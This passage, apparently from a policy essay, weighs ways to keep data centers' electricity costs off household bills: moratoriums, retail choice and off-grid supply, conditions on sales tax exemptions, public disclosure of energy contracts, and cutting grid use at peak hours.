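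So far these bans have barely slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Data Center Watch counts 75 delayed or canceled projects, but that figure covers every kind of local opposition, and a developer may withdraw long before a council votes on a ban. Most bans are also in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones, according to Tilton (2026) in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*.

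A local ban can protect residents from noise, but it does little for their electricity bills. If a data center moves to the next county, the same utility may serve it and spread the cost across both. A statewide ban can have the same problem. Some Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October, according to the Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). If developers moved most of the blocked projects to Ohio, which shares the PJM grid with Virginia, Virginia's households would still face most of the increase in capacity prices, and Ohio would collect the property tax. New York's pause should keep more of its benefit in the state, because New York has its own grid operator.

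In Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warns that states with moratoriums may lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue. He is probably right about investment and construction work, but fewer permanent jobs would be lost. The Jay project, for example, promised more than 800 construction jobs and only about 100 permanent ones.

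A national halt would stop developers from moving between states, but they could still go abroad. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, told Long and Webb's publication that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated this objection, and their bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That could keep American companies from building the same data centers in places such as the Persian Gulf, but it would do much less to slow China, which makes its own chips.

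### Letting data centers buy their power elsewhere

Some free-market critics want to let construction continue but end data centers' reliance on the utility. In R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, Hartman and Chandler propose giving business customers "retail choice", the right to buy electricity from competing suppliers. They would also let companies build power systems that aren't connected to the grid.

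Independent supply protects a utility's other customers from the loss when a project fails. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant for a data center that goes bankrupt while $650 million is still unpaid. The utility can ask its commission for permission to recover the money from its other customers. If an independent supplier had built the plant, its owners and lenders would have to find another buyer or absorb the loss, because they have no captive customers to charge.

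According to American Affairs, utilities spent heavily in the 1970s to meet growth in demand that then slowed, and customers paid higher rates to rescue many of them. That experience helped persuade states to open power generation to competition, so that investors would bear the cost of bad investments.

Hartman and Chandler think tariffs can't fully do the same job. A utility that borrows billions to serve data centers may look riskier to lenders, even if each data center pays its minimum charges. If a utility refinances $5 billion of debt at an interest rate a quarter of a percentage point higher, it pays another $12.5 million a year, which it normally recovers through electricity rates.

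State franchise law, which gives a utility the exclusive right to sell power in its territory, is the obstacle to leaving the shared system. A company can usually generate electricity for its own use, but in many states a separate firm cannot legally sell it power, even from a plant next door. American Affairs says such laws prevent data centers from furnishing their own supply in most states. Hartman and Chandler list Wisconsin, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan and Virginia among the states where businesses are pushing for competition. Virginia lets large customers choose another supplier, but Dominion's new minimum charge makes most of them pay twice for generation.

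Under retail choice, costs can still reach households in two ways. One is through the wires, which remain a monopoly. FERC's standard divides the cost of large regional lines among utilities in a way "roughly commensurate" with the benefits, but each state must then charge its data centers correctly. Hartman and Chandler suggest that data centers contract directly with competing transmission companies for lines that mainly benefit the data centers. They also want to cut the cost of the grid itself. They say that more than 90 percent of transmission projects are local ones that utilities initiate with little oversight and no competition.

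The larger problem is the wholesale price. A data center that contracts with an existing nuclear plant can leave its neighbors to compete for the remaining power. Households in PJM need the pledge's protection against such contracts, though Hartman and Chandler think the pledge went too far by ruling them out, because electricity law normally lets any customer buy from any plant. Customers in much of PJM already have retail choice, and it hasn't spared them from record capacity prices.

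Travis Kavulla's version in American Affairs deals with this better. He would require data centers to use non-utility suppliers, forbid utilities from selling them energy, and add a duty to bring new generation. That law would be much more intrusive than one that merely allowed competition. The same turbine shortage would also apply, so a legislature would have to decide whether data centers could open before their plants did.

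Fully off-grid data centers avoid both problems, except for their effect on gas prices. The bills from Donalds and from Hawley and Blumenthal would make data centers nationwide do something similar. But an off-grid data center has to pay for spare generators that a shared grid would provide more cheaply, and gas plants built beside it can pollute the neighborhood. Hartman and Chandler themselves consider grid service the most cost-effective option today.

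### Tax breaks as a way to set terms

Most states already give data centers a sales tax break that they could withhold. A 2025 CNBC investigation, cited by Common Dreams, found that 42 states either exempted data centers from some or all sales tax or had no sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost $1.6 billion in a year, and Georgia stood to lose $2.5 billion in the current fiscal year, Ruddock reported in March.

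These sums can easily exceed the effect on electricity bills. Virginia has roughly 3.4 million households, so its exemption works out at about $39 a month for each of them. The MIT estimate of data centers' effect on residential rates came to less than $4 a month. (The comparison flatters the critics somewhat, because some companies would have bought their servers in another state if Virginia had taxed them.)

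State lawmakers have become less generous with incentives for data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that about 11 percent of the newer data center bills offered or increased incentives, down from 32 percent in the set Bernard reviewed a year earlier. When Governor Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium, she signed a law barring data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. In March, Virginia's legislature was considering a budget that would end the state's tax exemption for data centers, a change the Data Center Coalition reportedly opposed.

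Ending a sales tax exemption for data centers doesn't change anyone's electricity rate, though it may discourage some projects. Keeping the exemption but attaching conditions could do more for ratepayers. Governor Josh Shapiro's GRID standards would do this in Pennsylvania if the legislature adopted them. At the state's 6 percent sales tax, a company that refused the terms would owe $600 million on $10 billion of servers. A state can also use the conditions to ask for things that a utility commission may have no power to order.

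A company could still turn down the tax exemption, or accept it and later break the terms. If it broke them, the state would need a right to reclaim the tax, which critics in Louisiana doubt their state has. Competition between states is another weakness, because neighboring states could offer the same exemption without conditions.

### Publishing energy use and contracts

Disclosure would help regulators and the public judge all of these arrangements. The Sierra Club's *Just Vaporware* calls for "universal transparency and reporting" and criticizes the nondisclosure agreements that keep local officials quiet. It cites a Wisconsin utility's disclosure that, unless the utility changed its practices, data centers for Microsoft and Oracle would add $1.5 billion to other customers' costs. Regulators can act on such estimates before they approve rates.

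The Sanders bill contains the most detailed reporting rule. Every quarter, the Department of Energy would publish each AI data center's energy use, infrastructure needs, financing and agreements with utilities. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the figures. Congress could pass these provisions without the moratorium, and they would make public much of the information that opponents of Meta's Louisiana project couldn't get.

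Companies object that energy figures can reveal their computing capacity to competitors. A state could reduce that risk by delaying the publication of hourly figures, while still releasing the contract length, minimum payment and estimated cost of service before the commission votes. Households need those last three details to judge whether they are paying for a substation built for a data center. A state could also forbid local officials from signing secrecy agreements, as one Wisconsin bill proposed. These measures would not make companies pay more, but they would make hidden discounts harder to defend.

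### Cutting use at peak times

A data center can also avoid much of its effect on the grid by drawing less power from it during the few hours a year when demand is highest. If the 5,000 megawatts of data centers in the earlier capacity example switched off or used their own power in those hours, the region wouldn't need more power plants, and existing customers would avoid the extra $20 million a day. The data centers would still raise energy prices somewhat in the other hours.

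Cutting power use for some hours each year may cost a company less than paying for capacity. Suppose a 500-megawatt data center cost $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years. Each idle hour would waste about $457,000 of equipment value, so 50 idle hours would waste $23 million. At PJM's July price, a year of capacity for 500 megawatts costs $59 million. If cutting its use let the company avoid that whole charge, it would save money as long as the data center was idle for less than about 130 hours a year. The company could reduce its losses by moving work to another data center or running on batteries.

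Some work can't stop, however. Industry groups in California have warned about cutting off computing for hospitals and governments. A data center that switched to diesel generators would keep computing but pollute the air, often on the hottest days. It is also hard to promise how many hours a data center would have to cut its grid use, since a cold winter or a broken transmission line could double the number.

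Existing tariffs can discourage flexibility. American Affairs points out that take-or-pay contracts charge a data center whether or not it uses the grid at peak times, so it gains little by cutting back. A commission could fix this by setting a lower minimum payment for capacity the utility may interrupt, provided the utility then built less for that customer.

Texas's 2025 law on emergency power cuts already makes some flexibility compulsory. In PJM, the states would have to do more, because FERC rejected most of the grid operator's plan to cut off data centers that bring no new supply. A state commission could write the requirement into a large-load tariff, but households would see no benefit in the capacity price until PJM counted the reduction in its demand forecast.
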